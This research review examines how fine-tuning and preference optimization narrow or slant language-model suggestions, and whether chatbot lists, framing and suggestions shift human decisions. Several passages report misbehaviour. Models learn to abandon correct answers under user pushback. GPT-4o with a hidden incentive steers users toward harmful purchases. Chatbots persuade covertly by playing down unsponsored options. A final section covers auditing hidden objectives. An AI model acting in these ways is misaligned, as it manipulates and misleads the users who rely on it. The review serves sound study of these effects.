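Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the sameness to the base model. They gave Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests to two sizes each of OLMo 3 and Tulu 3, at every training stage after the base model. Responses to most requests already had a mean pairwise similarity above 0.7 after supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages raised it only slightly.

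Part of the apparent conflict with Instruct's loss of 23 points during preference optimization comes from the scale. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the variety of poems by a large Tulu 3 model as 1 minus their mean similarity. Variety fell from about 0.21 after fine-tuning to 0.11 after preference optimization. That is a drop of almost half, but on the similarity scale it is a modest rise from 0.79 to 0.89.

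Supervised fine-tuning could create the sameness or bring out favorites the base model already had. To test which, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five test topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The model still developed a clear favorite image for every topic except hope.

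They then repeated the training with one extra metaphor per topic. The image the model already favored rose to between 48% and 92% of answers when the extra metaphor used it, while the sixth most common image reached only 1% to 12%. The model did not adopt food images at all. After training on a sentence that compared time to a sandwich, it still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

Even base models strongly favored one answer when the prompt resembled a chatbot's reply. Llama's base model completed "Here is a metaphor about time" with varied images, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers added "Sure! Happy to help" before that text, 87% of the completions compared time to a river. With the same opening, 85% of completions from OLMo 3's base model compared time to a thief.

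These experiments show that base models favor certain options before they are trained to answer requests, but not where those preferences come from. Text on the web now includes many chatbot conversations, so a base model that continues a cheerful assistant's sentence may be imitating older chatbots, whose sameness could have come from their own training after the base stage. Fortier and colleagues did not examine the texts used to train the base models.

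Their conclusion that fine-tuning can amplify a favorite but not introduce one is also too strong. Five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor were enough for the model to learn it, and real fine-tuning sets contain millions of examples. Fine-tuning also doesn't always narrow output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs (2026)* reports that it can correct a model whose output is too varied or too uniform for a given purpose.

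The findings are compatible if the base model supplies the favorites and the fine-tuning data affects how far they crowd out everything else.

### How a taste for the familiar narrows answers

Preference optimization could narrow output even if every rater were careful and no one wanted uniform answers. Zhang and colleagues build on psychology findings that people tend to like familiar, easily processed text. If two answers are equally good, a rater may choose the more conventional one, and training then makes conventional answers more likely.

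To test the first step, they used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers to the same request and measured how typical each answer was by its probability under a base model. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical had 42% to 47% higher odds of being rated the more helpful of the two. In four other collections, some with ratings by models, the preferred answer was the more typical one in 54% to 62% of pairs.

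The second step is mathematical. Suppose the reward for an answer is its usefulness plus a bonus for familiarity:

reward = usefulness + α ln *p*

Here *p* is the probability of the answer in the model before preference optimization, and α is the weight that raters give to familiarity. Training raises the expected reward but penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, and β is the strength of that penalty. The best solution to this problem gives each answer a probability proportional to

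*p* × exp(reward/β) = *p*^(1 + α/β) × exp(usefulness/β)

If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. Training then raises each probability to the power 1 + α/β and rescales the results to add up to one. The power is greater than 1 whenever raters favor familiar answers. This has the same effect on whole answers as a lower temperature has on single tokens.

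For example, suppose a model has four equally useful ideas for the city official, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and retimed signals have the modest lead. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the power is 3. The cubes of the probabilities are 0.064, 0.027, 0.008 and 0.001. They add up to 0.1, so dividing each by 0.1 gives the new probabilities. The last column shows a power of 6.

| Idea | Before | Power of 3 | Power of 6 |
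|---|---|---|---|
| Retimed signals | 40% | 64% | 84% |
| Bus lane | 30% | 27% | 15% |
| Congestion charge | 20% | 8% | 1% |
| Car-free street | 10% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

If a hundred officials had asked the model for options, it would have suggested the car-free street ten times before this training and about once afterward, although no rater thought it was a worse idea.

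The same sharpening can strengthen a slant or reverse it, depending on how the probability is divided among the answers. If a model gives one left-wing proposal a probability of 60% and one right-wing proposal 40%, a power of 3 raises the left-wing share to 77%. But the power applies to each answer separately. If the 60% is split evenly among six left-wing proposals, the right-wing proposal is the most likely answer, and the left-wing share falls to about 9%.

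The argument explains only part of the observed narrowing. In the large Tulu 3 model, the variety of poems fell from 0.45 in the base model to 0.21 after supervised fine-tuning, so about 70% of the total loss happened before the model had seen any preference data. The HelpSteer estimates use the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of a whole answer, so they support the direction of the effect but can't be used to calculate its size.

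### Asking for answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no new training. A user who asks for one joke about coffee gets the most typical joke, but if the user asks for a *distribution* of jokes, they argue, the most typical response is itself a varied set. With their prompt, Verbalized Sampling, the user asks for five responses and the probability of each. In one version, the user asks for responses that each have a probability below 10%, and lowering that limit makes the responses more varied.

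The prompt made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as a direct request did. In the large Tulu 3 model, it kept the variety of poems at around 0.30 after preference optimization, compared with 0.11 for direct requests. Larger models gained more from the prompt, which sometimes made smaller models write worse text.

Much of the benefit may come simply from asking for several answers at once. People rated how different pairs of texts were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

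| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text at a time | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| Several texts | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| Several texts with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list achieved over 90% of the gain from Verbalized Sampling, but for poems and stories most of the gain came from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity (2026)* found that, on simple questions, Verbalized Sampling had no advantage over a plain request for all the answers. With a limit of 100 answers, GPT-4o reached 78% coverage with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt and 93% with the plain request.

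An official who already asks for a list of ideas may therefore gain little from also asking for probabilities. But the results show, as Deng and colleagues' experiments with personas did, that a better prompt can still elicit many of the less likely ideas after training.

### From ketchup to pesto

Parikh audited 102 models and found that they name one brand and pick another. When he looked for the origin of the picks, he saw preferences move in the opposite direction to the one expected from sharpening, which should strengthen whatever the base model already prefers.

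He used three sequences of published models: OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Tulu 3 8B. For each of the 26 kinds of product in which the audit had found a switch, he showed each model a list of three brands, including the one that models usually name (such as Nike) and the one they usually pick (such as Brooks). He asked which brand the model would pick, started the reply with "I'd pick", and measured the probability of each brand coming next. He also reversed the order of the list, because base models favor whichever brand comes first. The table shows how often the brand models usually pick had a higher probability than the one they usually name.

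| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Change during preference optimization (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points (16 to 33) |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points (6 to 16) |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points (7 to 25) |

Reinforcement learning left the picks roughly where preference optimization had put them.

OLMo 3's preference data contains too few relevant examples to have taught the models which brands to recommend in 26 markets, for instance by praising Brooks and criticizing Nike. Parikh searched the 260,000 preference pairs for requests that mentioned one of the 26 products along with a word such as "recommend" or "best". The first brand in the answer was the models' usual pick in only three of the better answers and one of the worse ones.

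The change also went beyond brands. When Parikh asked OLMo 3 7B to choose a sauce, the base model gave pesto a probability of 5%. This rose to 27% after supervised fine-tuning and 67% after preference optimization, while ketchup fell from 72% in the base model to 6%. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for about a third of pesto's rise. Sharpening alone would have widened ketchup's lead over pesto, since raising the base model's probabilities to the power of 3 would have taken it from about 14 to 1 to about 3,000 to 1.

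The base models already associate some of the eventual picks with advice. Tulu's base model continued "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples, but continued "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10. Preference optimization may therefore make a model sound more like a knowledgeable adviser, which could also lead it to favor the brands such an adviser would recommend. This would explain why specialist brands gain in so many markets, but nobody has tested it directly.

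Parikh suspects that the models that judge the training answers are a source of slant. GPT-4o rated the answers in Tulu 3's preference data, so he looked at products for which GPT-4o recommends a different brand from the one Tulu's base model favors. Preference optimization moved Tulu's picks toward GPT-4o's brand by 8 points, with a 90% interval from 2 to 14.

This is weak evidence that the taste came from GPT-4o. Parikh had to use the current GPT-4o instead of the 2024 version that rated the data. GPT-4o also shares many of its recommendations with other models, so a shift toward their common taste would look much the same. In half of OLMo 3's pairs, the better answer comes from Qwen3-32B and the worse one from a much smaller model. A similar test with Qwen3-32B's favorite brands found changes of −4 and +3 points in the two OLMo sequences, neither clearly different from zero.

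Parikh also cautions that all three sequences come from one lab and share much of their recipe, and that the search of the data could have missed indirect associations. In OLMo 3 7B, the timing also depends on the measure. When he had the model choose from its own earlier lists, the probability of the usual pick rose by 14 points during preference optimization, but the share of answers that named it rose by only 2. Most of the change in those answers came during reinforcement learning.

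### Traits that no training example shows

It is puzzling that answers about other subjects could change a model's choice of sauce. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar puzzle in OLMo 3 7B, with better evidence about the cause. The researchers asked the model factual questions that it could answer correctly, then told it that it was wrong. The model gave up the right answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference optimization.

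The preference data contained no clear case of a model giving in like this. But Qwen3-32B, which wrote the preferred answers in half of the pairs, gives in about 22 times as often as the small model that wrote the rejected ones. Training on those pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

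The swap is strong evidence that the model learned a difference between the two writers that cannot be seen in any single pair. The signal was also spread thinly across the data, since removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not fix the problem. The problem does not affect every model trained this way. Giving in became slightly less common during preference optimization in the published Tulu 3 models, whose data came from a larger pool of writers. Brand preferences could spread the same way, but the test with Qwen3-32B's favorites did not support this.

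The content of the preference data still matters. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn (2026)* found that a lean toward harmless options appeared during preference optimization in the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model but not in its Think counterpart. Instruct's preference pairs compared chat replies, while Think's compared strong and weak answers to reasoning tasks.

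Training data is a possible source of political slant. According to *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data? (2025)*, left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in OLMo 3's data by 1.8 to 1 in pretraining, 6.3 to 1 in supervised fine-tuning and 4.5 to 1 in preference optimization, though less than 3% of the fine-tuning documents leaned either way. The higher ratios after pretraining could help explain why conversational models leaned further left than base models in Rozado's study, but the counts do not show that the documents caused the slant.

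A slant can also match the interests of a model's makers, but that doesn't show they wanted it. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, asked seven pairs of base and finished models which side had acted more justifiably in invented disputes between two countries. In six pairs, later training moved the answers in the direction associated with the developer's country or region. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from near neutrality to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favor. The base models may have had leanings that a forced choice did not bring out. The study also did not examine the training data or the people who prepared it, so it supports the claim that the slant arises in later training better than the title's claim that humans are the cause.

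These studies show that a model can acquire a slant that nobody chose and that appears in no training example. A developer could find no mention of bus lanes in any preference pair and still release a model that suggests them less often than before. To catch such a change, the developer would have to compare option sets collected before and after each training stage.

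## Whether the options offered change what people decide

To learn whether slanted or narrow lists change decisions, researchers have to compare people who saw different lists. The effect of the list itself is hard to isolate because chatbots usually also describe the options and recommend some over others.

A chatbot could move the official toward retimed signals in three ways. It could argue for them, for example by citing a city where they cut delays. It could frame the choice, for example by calling the bus lane "a lane taken from drivers". Or it could leave the bus lane out of the options, which is the only one of the three that can have an agenda effect.

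*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) counts cherry-picked facts and missing background as forms of political bias. A text can list a bus lane as an option and still leave out facts about it. A suspicious official could then look up bus lanes, but might not think to do so if the option were missing from the list.

Most experiments on chatbot influence keep the options fixed and vary what the model says about them. Only two of the experiments below change the options and nothing else.

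### Adding and removing options

In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave people 307 moral dilemmas, about half of them adapted from film plots. In one version, people chose between two opposing actions. In the other, they could also choose a compromise that served part of both aims, or a "reframed" option that changed the terms of the conflict. If a city were divided over a bus lane, for example, reserving the lane for buses only at rush hour would be a compromise.

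Five people judged each four-option dilemma, and the researchers counted the majority's choice. In about 60% of the dilemmas, the majority chose one of the added options. People given only two options necessarily decided those dilemmas differently, because that choice was not available to them.

If people had chosen at random, one of the added options would have won half the time. Compromises won in 35% to 38% of the dilemmas, well above the 25% expected by chance, but reframed options won in only about 25%. People may have been nearly indifferent to the reframed options, in which case they would lose little from a list without them.

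The experiment probably overstates the effect of omitting an option in a conversation, because participants could not add options of their own, as people in a conversation can. Suppose 36 of 100 officials would choose the rush-hour bus lane from a list, and 12 of them would think of it even if it were not listed. Leaving it out would then change 24 decisions instead of 36. The experiment also had few participants, and different people judged the two versions.

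Fifteen language models answered the same dilemmas. They chose an added option in 41% of the dilemmas where people had written the added options and in 82% of those where GPT-5 had written them. People chose the two kinds about equally often. The human-written and GPT-5-written options were for different dilemmas, so something other than who wrote them could explain the gap. If who wrote them does explain it, the source of the options matters most when a model makes the choice itself, as the agents that picked films and books did in the study by Matz and colleagues.

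Removing options can also help people. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game about containing a wildfire, in which they repeatedly chose a burning tile. An AI agent scored every possible move from 0 to 1, and the system blocked moves that scored too far below the best one. If three moves score 1, 0.9 and 0.4 and the permitted gap is 0.2, the player can choose only between the first two. The system also added a small random bonus to the score of every move except the best. With a gap of 0 and almost no bonus, the player carries out the agent's choice, and with a gap of 1, every move is allowed.

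Players who used the system scored about 30% higher than players with a free choice. They also scored more than 2% higher than the agent, which was itself far better than people playing alone, so the players contributed something that the agent lacked.

This result depends on conditions that policy advice seldom meets. The system and the players both aimed to raise a single score, whereas the proposer in the setter model gains by withholding what the voters want. The players could also see the blocked tiles, which appeared faded on the screen, but a chatbot does not show the policy options it leaves out.

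Neither experiment used a list that a chatbot had narrowed in response to an open-ended request. A closer test would give officials lists that are identical except for one option deleted at random, let them ask for more options or add their own, and record what they choose.

### Order, description and hidden incentives

Changing the order of a list is a milder intervention than shortening it. Salvi and colleagues measured the effect of order separately from that of persuasion in their experiments, in which 2,012 participants each chose an e-book from a catalog of about 5,500. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the displayed books as "sponsored", so people choosing at random would have picked one about 20% of the time.

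| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

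The search engine and the neutral chatbot did not differ significantly. The share of sponsored choices more than doubled when the chatbot was instructed to persuade. The five models in the study, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, did not clearly differ. Labels and a warning made participants better at spotting the promotion but did not significantly change what they chose.

The models persuaded people largely by playing down the books without a sponsor. They added caveats to these books far more often than to sponsored ones, and described them in 67 fewer words on average. Of the eleven tactics the researchers tracked, these caveats best predicted whether people chose a sponsored book, followed by flat descriptions. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this is a correlation. But if a lukewarm description discourages people from choosing an option almost as much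 as leaving it out, an inclusion rate will miss the effect, because the option still counts as present.

Participants had little at stake. Books in the catalog cost $7.40 on average, but only 30% to 39% of participants in each condition kept their book when offered a dollar instead. Salvi and colleagues infer from the similar rates that persuaded participants really wanted their books. However, most people in every condition preferred the dollar, so they had less reason to resist a suggestion than an official choosing a traffic plan has.

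Concern about such influence predates chatbots. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* reports that search results favoring one view of whether people are born gay raised the number of participants who held that view by 17.8%, from 135 to 159.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave an assistant a hidden incentive. Their 233 participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or personal problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario offered one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, the harmful options were a product that probably did not exist, one that exceeded the budget, and one whose subscription fees would later exceed it.

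Participants rated the four options, talked with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. In the neutral condition, the researchers instructed the model to serve the user. In the manipulative condition, they told it that it would earn 100 points for steering the participant to one harmful option, 50 for another and none for the good one.

Participants switched to a harmful purchase in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 28.3% with the neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, still a large gap.) For personal problems, the rates were 42.3% and 12.8%. A third version, which also had a list of established psychological tactics, was no more effective.

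All four options remained available, so the assistant could influence choices only through argument and framing. The experiment shows that including the best option does not protect people from an adviser with an incentive to steer them to another. The experiment was close to a worst case, because the assistant's incentive was the opposite of the user's interest. Participants were also choosing among invented, unbranded products for an imaginary user, so they could not check the advice against their own experience.

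*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) used a task closer to policymaking, in which people divided a budget among four areas of government before and after talking with a liberal, conservative or neutral model. The four areas were fixed, so this experiment could not test the effect of omitting options either.

### Influence without a recommendation

A suggestion may influence people even if they don't accept it. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports on two experiments with more than 2,500 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some saw suggestions from a model that the researchers had biased toward one side. For example, after "In my view", the model suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates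 the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

Participants who saw the biased suggestions, including those who accepted none of them, ended up almost half a point closer to the model's side on a scale from 1 to 5 than those who did not see them. About three-quarters of the participants with AI support called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

Labeling finished texts as AI-written does not seem to make them less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages about policies moved readers' views by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, and telling readers that an AI wrote the messages did not significantly change this effect.

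The essay questions had two familiar answers, so the suggestions supplied reasons rather than options. Even so, the result suggests that reading a chatbot's list may change how an official thinks about traffic, even if she rejects every idea on it. Mor Naaman of Cornell University, one of the researchers, warns that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. The experiments measured opinions after an essay, not votes, so they don't show that suggestions could change an election result. Naaman writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI. An official who did the same would have her own list to compare with the chatbot's.

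The model in those experiments took a side. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (September 2026), Rahman, Sadek and Desai tested models instructed not to. The researchers asked 200 American adults to advise people on three real dilemmas from an online forum, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner likes the current one. Each dilemma set personal interests against obligations to other people.

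Participants wrote advice on the first dilemma without AI. Before advising on the second, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models had instructions not to recommend an action or promote any value. The other 50 instead read a fixed AI-written text that restated considerations from the dilemma. Everyone advised on the third dilemma without AI.

After each dilemma, participants rated on a six-point scale how much they resembled people with various values. Their score was the average for personal values, such as independence and achievement, minus the average for social values, such as security and care for others. Since the first dilemma, this score had risen by 0.31 to 0.43 points more (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) among people who had talked with a model than among those who had read the fixed text. After the third dilemma, the difference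 was close to zero.

These conversations changed how people rated their values, but the study does not show that they changed anyone's decision, because the researchers did not score which action the advice favored. The shift in ratings could have come from the exchange itself or from added content, since a conversation could raise new considerations while the fixed text only restated those in the dilemma. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which an interactive writing assistant changed attitudes more than the same suggestions did as static text, which suggests that the exchange matters.

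A temporary shift could still affect a decision someone makes right after the conversation. All three models moved people in the same direction, so consulting a second one would probably not have canceled the effect. The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgments had an effect for two weeks.

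### Influence that resembles deliberation

Influence is not always harmful. An official who learns from a chatbot how a congestion charge works may have good reason to change her mind. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a way to tell good influence from bad that doesn't require prior agreement on which policies are best.

Their standard is the *deliberative poll*, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. A random sample of citizens state their views on an issue, read balanced briefing material, discuss the issue in small groups, question competing experts, and then state their views again. The aim is to find out what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider the issue properly. If conversations with a chatbot move opinion in the same direction, that is some evidence that people are responding to information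 and reasons.

The researchers assigned each of 4,088 Americans to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, and one of 12 topics. The topics covered 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, voting, energy and the behavior of chatbots, taken from four deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, which had no instruction to persuade them. The others talked with it about travel.

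After participants discussed the topic, their ratings of the proposals changed by an average of 0.94 points on an 11-point scale for the political topics and 1.30 for the topics about chatbots. Part of this change is noise, since people seldom give exactly the same ratings twice. More importantly, proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support in the conversations (*p* = 0.02 for the political topics and 0.01 for the chatbot topics). This pattern did not appear among people who talked about travel, so merely using a chatbot or answering the questions twice cannot explain it.

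Research on conspiracy theories also suggests that much of a model's effect on belief comes from the information it provides. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a model that supplied facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 11.6 points, about as much as one that was told to persuade. A model told to persuade without using evidence reduced it by only 3.8 points.

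One objection to reading the match with deliberative polls as a sign of good influence is that the conversations did not bring people closer together. The standard deviation of participants' views fell by 0.13 in the original polls but rose by 0.10 to 0.11 after the conversations, though this rise was not clearly larger than in the travel group (*p* = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed in the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, but they did not test this. Average opinion can move in the right direction even when people don't have to listen to others who disagree with them, as they do in a deliberative poll.

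Deliberative polls are not neutral either. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that experts must choose what goes into the briefing material, and that the method reflects Western liberal ideas about democracy. They also advise against training models to match the polls, because a model might have better information than the participants in an old poll had. The models' training data may also include the polls' results, since all four polls took place by 2023.

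Factual claims can persuade people even when they are wrong. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) estimates that a chatbot designed for maximum persuasion would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition in its experiments, and warns that such chatbots may make many more inaccurate claims. The false claims may not be what persuades people, because telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive.

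Hewitt and colleagues supplied the proposals, so their study has the same main limitation for option sets as the Swedish election study. Even a perfect match on all 65 proposals would not show which ones a chatbot leaves out when it has to suggest its own.

### What ministers and officials ask chatbots

Experiments with paid volunteers cannot show how chatbots affect government. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (2026) gathers what is known about this effect in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that campaigns for oversight of automated systems, calls it an interim account.

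The clearest example is Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister. He told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often uses AI chatbots, particularly Claude, for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He describes his thoughts to the chatbot, asks it to put them in order and add two or three ideas, reflects, and repeats this four or five times. AlgorithmWatch filed a freedom-of-information request for the prompts he had written in his official capacity, and his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots as minister.

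Both statements can be true if the ministry counts this use as private. In that case, the law on access to official records would not cover the requests most likely to affect policy. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister, Dorothee Bär. The chancellor's office had not replied by its deadline, but Chancellor Friedrich Merz has said publicly that he tried an AI tool on a pension bill and was astonished by what it offered, down to specific wording.

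At the request of *New Scientist*, the British government released seven questions that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT. They included which podcasts he should appear on and why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious". Civil servants also used Redbox, a chatbot built for them, which had more than 6,000 users and handled 30,000 messages a week in summer 2025. The government began to replace it with commercial products that autumn.

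AlgorithmWatch also tested models on the kind of request an official might write. In one test, a policy analyst asked for replies to two emails about AI regulation, one from the office of Saskia Esken, a center-left Social Democrat, and one from that of Merz, a center-right Christian Democrat. Each reply had to state which position the evidence supported. The model wrote to Esken's office that the evidence favored strong regulation and to Merz's office that it favored caution, both with "medium confidence".

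AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician. But the emails also differed in opinion. Esken's supported strong rules, while Merz's expressed concern about the burden on companies, so the model may have responded to those opinions and not to the names. Either explanation is a problem for a minister who wants an accurate account of the evidence, but they call for different precautions. If the opinions caused the reversal, an official could avoid it by leaving her own view out of the request.

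Another test changed only the source of an argument for nuclear power. A model rated the argument's strength at 0.78 out of 1 when the source was a university research institute, and at 0.58 when it was the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model treated it as implausible that the foundation would say this. A human reader might instead conclude that an argument must be strong if it has convinced an opponent.

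These tests were small, and AlgorithmWatch reports that similar changes often made no difference. The tests show that details an official would not expect to matter can change how a model interprets the evidence, but they do not show how often this happens or whether it has affected a decision. AlgorithmWatch supports the advice that officials try several prompts for each task. Doing so would reveal a conclusion that depends on the prompt's wording, but not an option that the model omits under every prompt.

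### The tariff formula of April 2025

The best-known suspected case of a chatbot shaping policy is the set of tariffs the Trump administration announced in April 2025, though the link remains unproven. The tariffs included high rates on very poor countries that rarely buy American goods. Observers worked backward from the rates to a simple formula, based on the US trade deficit with each country divided by US imports from it. According to AlgorithmWatch, several chatbots gave this formula when asked how to solve trade deficits, and warned that it was extremely simplistic and risky.

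The match is consistent with the suspicion that someone in the administration had asked a chatbot. But officials and chatbots could also have chosen the same obvious calculation independently, since anyone who treats a trade deficit as the problem might divide it by imports. The Office of the US Trade Representative published its own derivation of the formula, citing economic research, but this could have been either the source of the formula or a justification written afterward.

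AlgorithmWatch calls the case "admittedly unprovable". Chat logs or drafts from before the announcement would be much better evidence than the match. Even if they showed that a chatbot had supplied the formula, the administration might already have decided to base tariffs on trade deficits. The chatbot would then have influenced the rates but not the choice of policy.

### One rule, several readings

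Officials also use chatbots to summarize documents, and a summary can leave out parts of a policy just as a list can leave out options. *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) compared how models interpret the Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. This rule governed which countries could get the most powerful American AI systems, and the Trump administration revoked it.

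ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all described the rule as a national security document when asked only what it was about. The researchers then gave each model the same detailed checklist. ChatGPT and Claude identified the rule's cybersecurity safeguards, compliance requirements and audits, while Grok still treated it mainly as an export control.

The comparison covered 91 model policies and another 883 documents on AI governance. Each model divided weight among five themes, including national security, civil rights and competition. Grok typically gave more than 70% of the weight to a single theme, while ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely as Grok to identify several goals in a policy that had them. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi, behaved more like Grok.

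A model that covers many themes is not always more accurate, since some laws have one main purpose. Carvão and colleagues based their checklist on expert advice, but its five themes may reward models that find something under each. They caution that they cannot say whether the differences come from training, product design or the instructions that companies add, and that an update could change them. They recommend that agencies record which model and version they used, how they prompted it and how they checked the results.

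Comparing vendors would not have helped an official who asked only the simple question, because all three models gave much the same answer. If she had used the checklist, her choice of vendor would have mattered, because the models' answers differed more. An analyst who relied on Grok's reading could have recommended repealing the rule to free up exports without realizing that repeal would also remove the audits and safeguards. The study compared the models' readings and did not test what analysts who used them would recommend.

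## What measured slant can show about a hidden objective

Suppose the company behind a chatbot also sells software for traffic signals, and the chatbot keeps advising city officials to retime their signals. An auditor might suspect a *hidden objective*, a goal that a model pursues without disclosing it to the user. The auditor could argue that the chatbot's lists favor signals more than transport planners do, even when officials reword the request. Since more signal projects mean more sales for the company, the auditor could conclude that the model is trying to increase those sales.

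This argument's conclusion could be false even if all its evidence is correct. Almost any lean benefits somebody. A lean toward bus lanes, for example, would benefit bus manufacturers. The lists could favor signals because of the training text or because raters preferred familiar advice. The official may have mentioned signals herself, and the chatbot may have gone along with her. Or retiming signals, which is cheap and quick, may be the best advice for most cities.

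These explanations predict different behavior when the company's interests change. Suppose the company sells its signal business and buys a bus manufacturer, and the model learns of this. A model that pursued the company's sales would start to recommend bus lanes, while one that repeated its training text would go on recommending signals. More lists from before the sale would not help the auditor tell the two apart.

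### Stable leans that serve no evident purpose

A lean can be strong, stable and common to many models without benefiting anyone. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had five models from four companies choose between two numbers, two baby names or two fictional cities. They showed each pair in both orders and worded the question in 50 ways. Each model chose the larger number in 70% to 79% of comparisons, though no company profits from that preference. Four of the five models chose names that start with a vowel over other names about three-quarters of the time. Small changes in the question could strengthen or remove some of these leans, usually for no reason the researchers could find.

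If a model can favor large numbers for no purpose, it can favor traffic signals for no purpose too. Finding no praise for signals in the training data would not prove that the preference serves a purpose, because preference optimization can produce a slant that is absent from every training example.

Comparing models from rival companies helps somewhat. If competitors' chatbots favor signals just as much, one company's signal business is a poor explanation for the slant. But rivals can share interests. All eleven models that Trabelsi and colleagues tested overrated AI jobs and degrees, and all their developers gain from enthusiasm for AI. Rival models also aren't fully independent, since their developers train them on much of the same web text and sometimes on answers by other companies' models. A slant that appears in only one company's models is more suspicious, though that company's raters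 could have caused it by accident.

### Whether the favored option is better

Researchers can test whether a model favors an option for its content by keeping the content the same and changing only the label. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to news. For each of 3,855 events, a model chose among three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. The researchers also hid the outlets' names or swapped them between articles.

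Most of the larger models favored left-leaning and centrist outlets. Swapping the outlet names noticeably changed which articles they chose, and they chose right-leaning articles more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Some of the apparent preference for left-wing content was therefore a preference for certain outlets. Telling the models not to favor any source did little to reduce the skew and sometimes made it worse.

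A preference for a name can be reasonable, because a name carries information. In another experiment by Khan and colleagues, models favored the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health but only 19% of the time for papers on computer vision, much as a sensible reader might.

The researchers did not establish what caused these preferences. They counted how often each outlet's name appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten collections of training text. The counts did not explain the rankings, since Fox News had a high count but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts but ranked high. This result weakens only the simplest explanation based on training text, because the counts do not distinguish praise from criticism.

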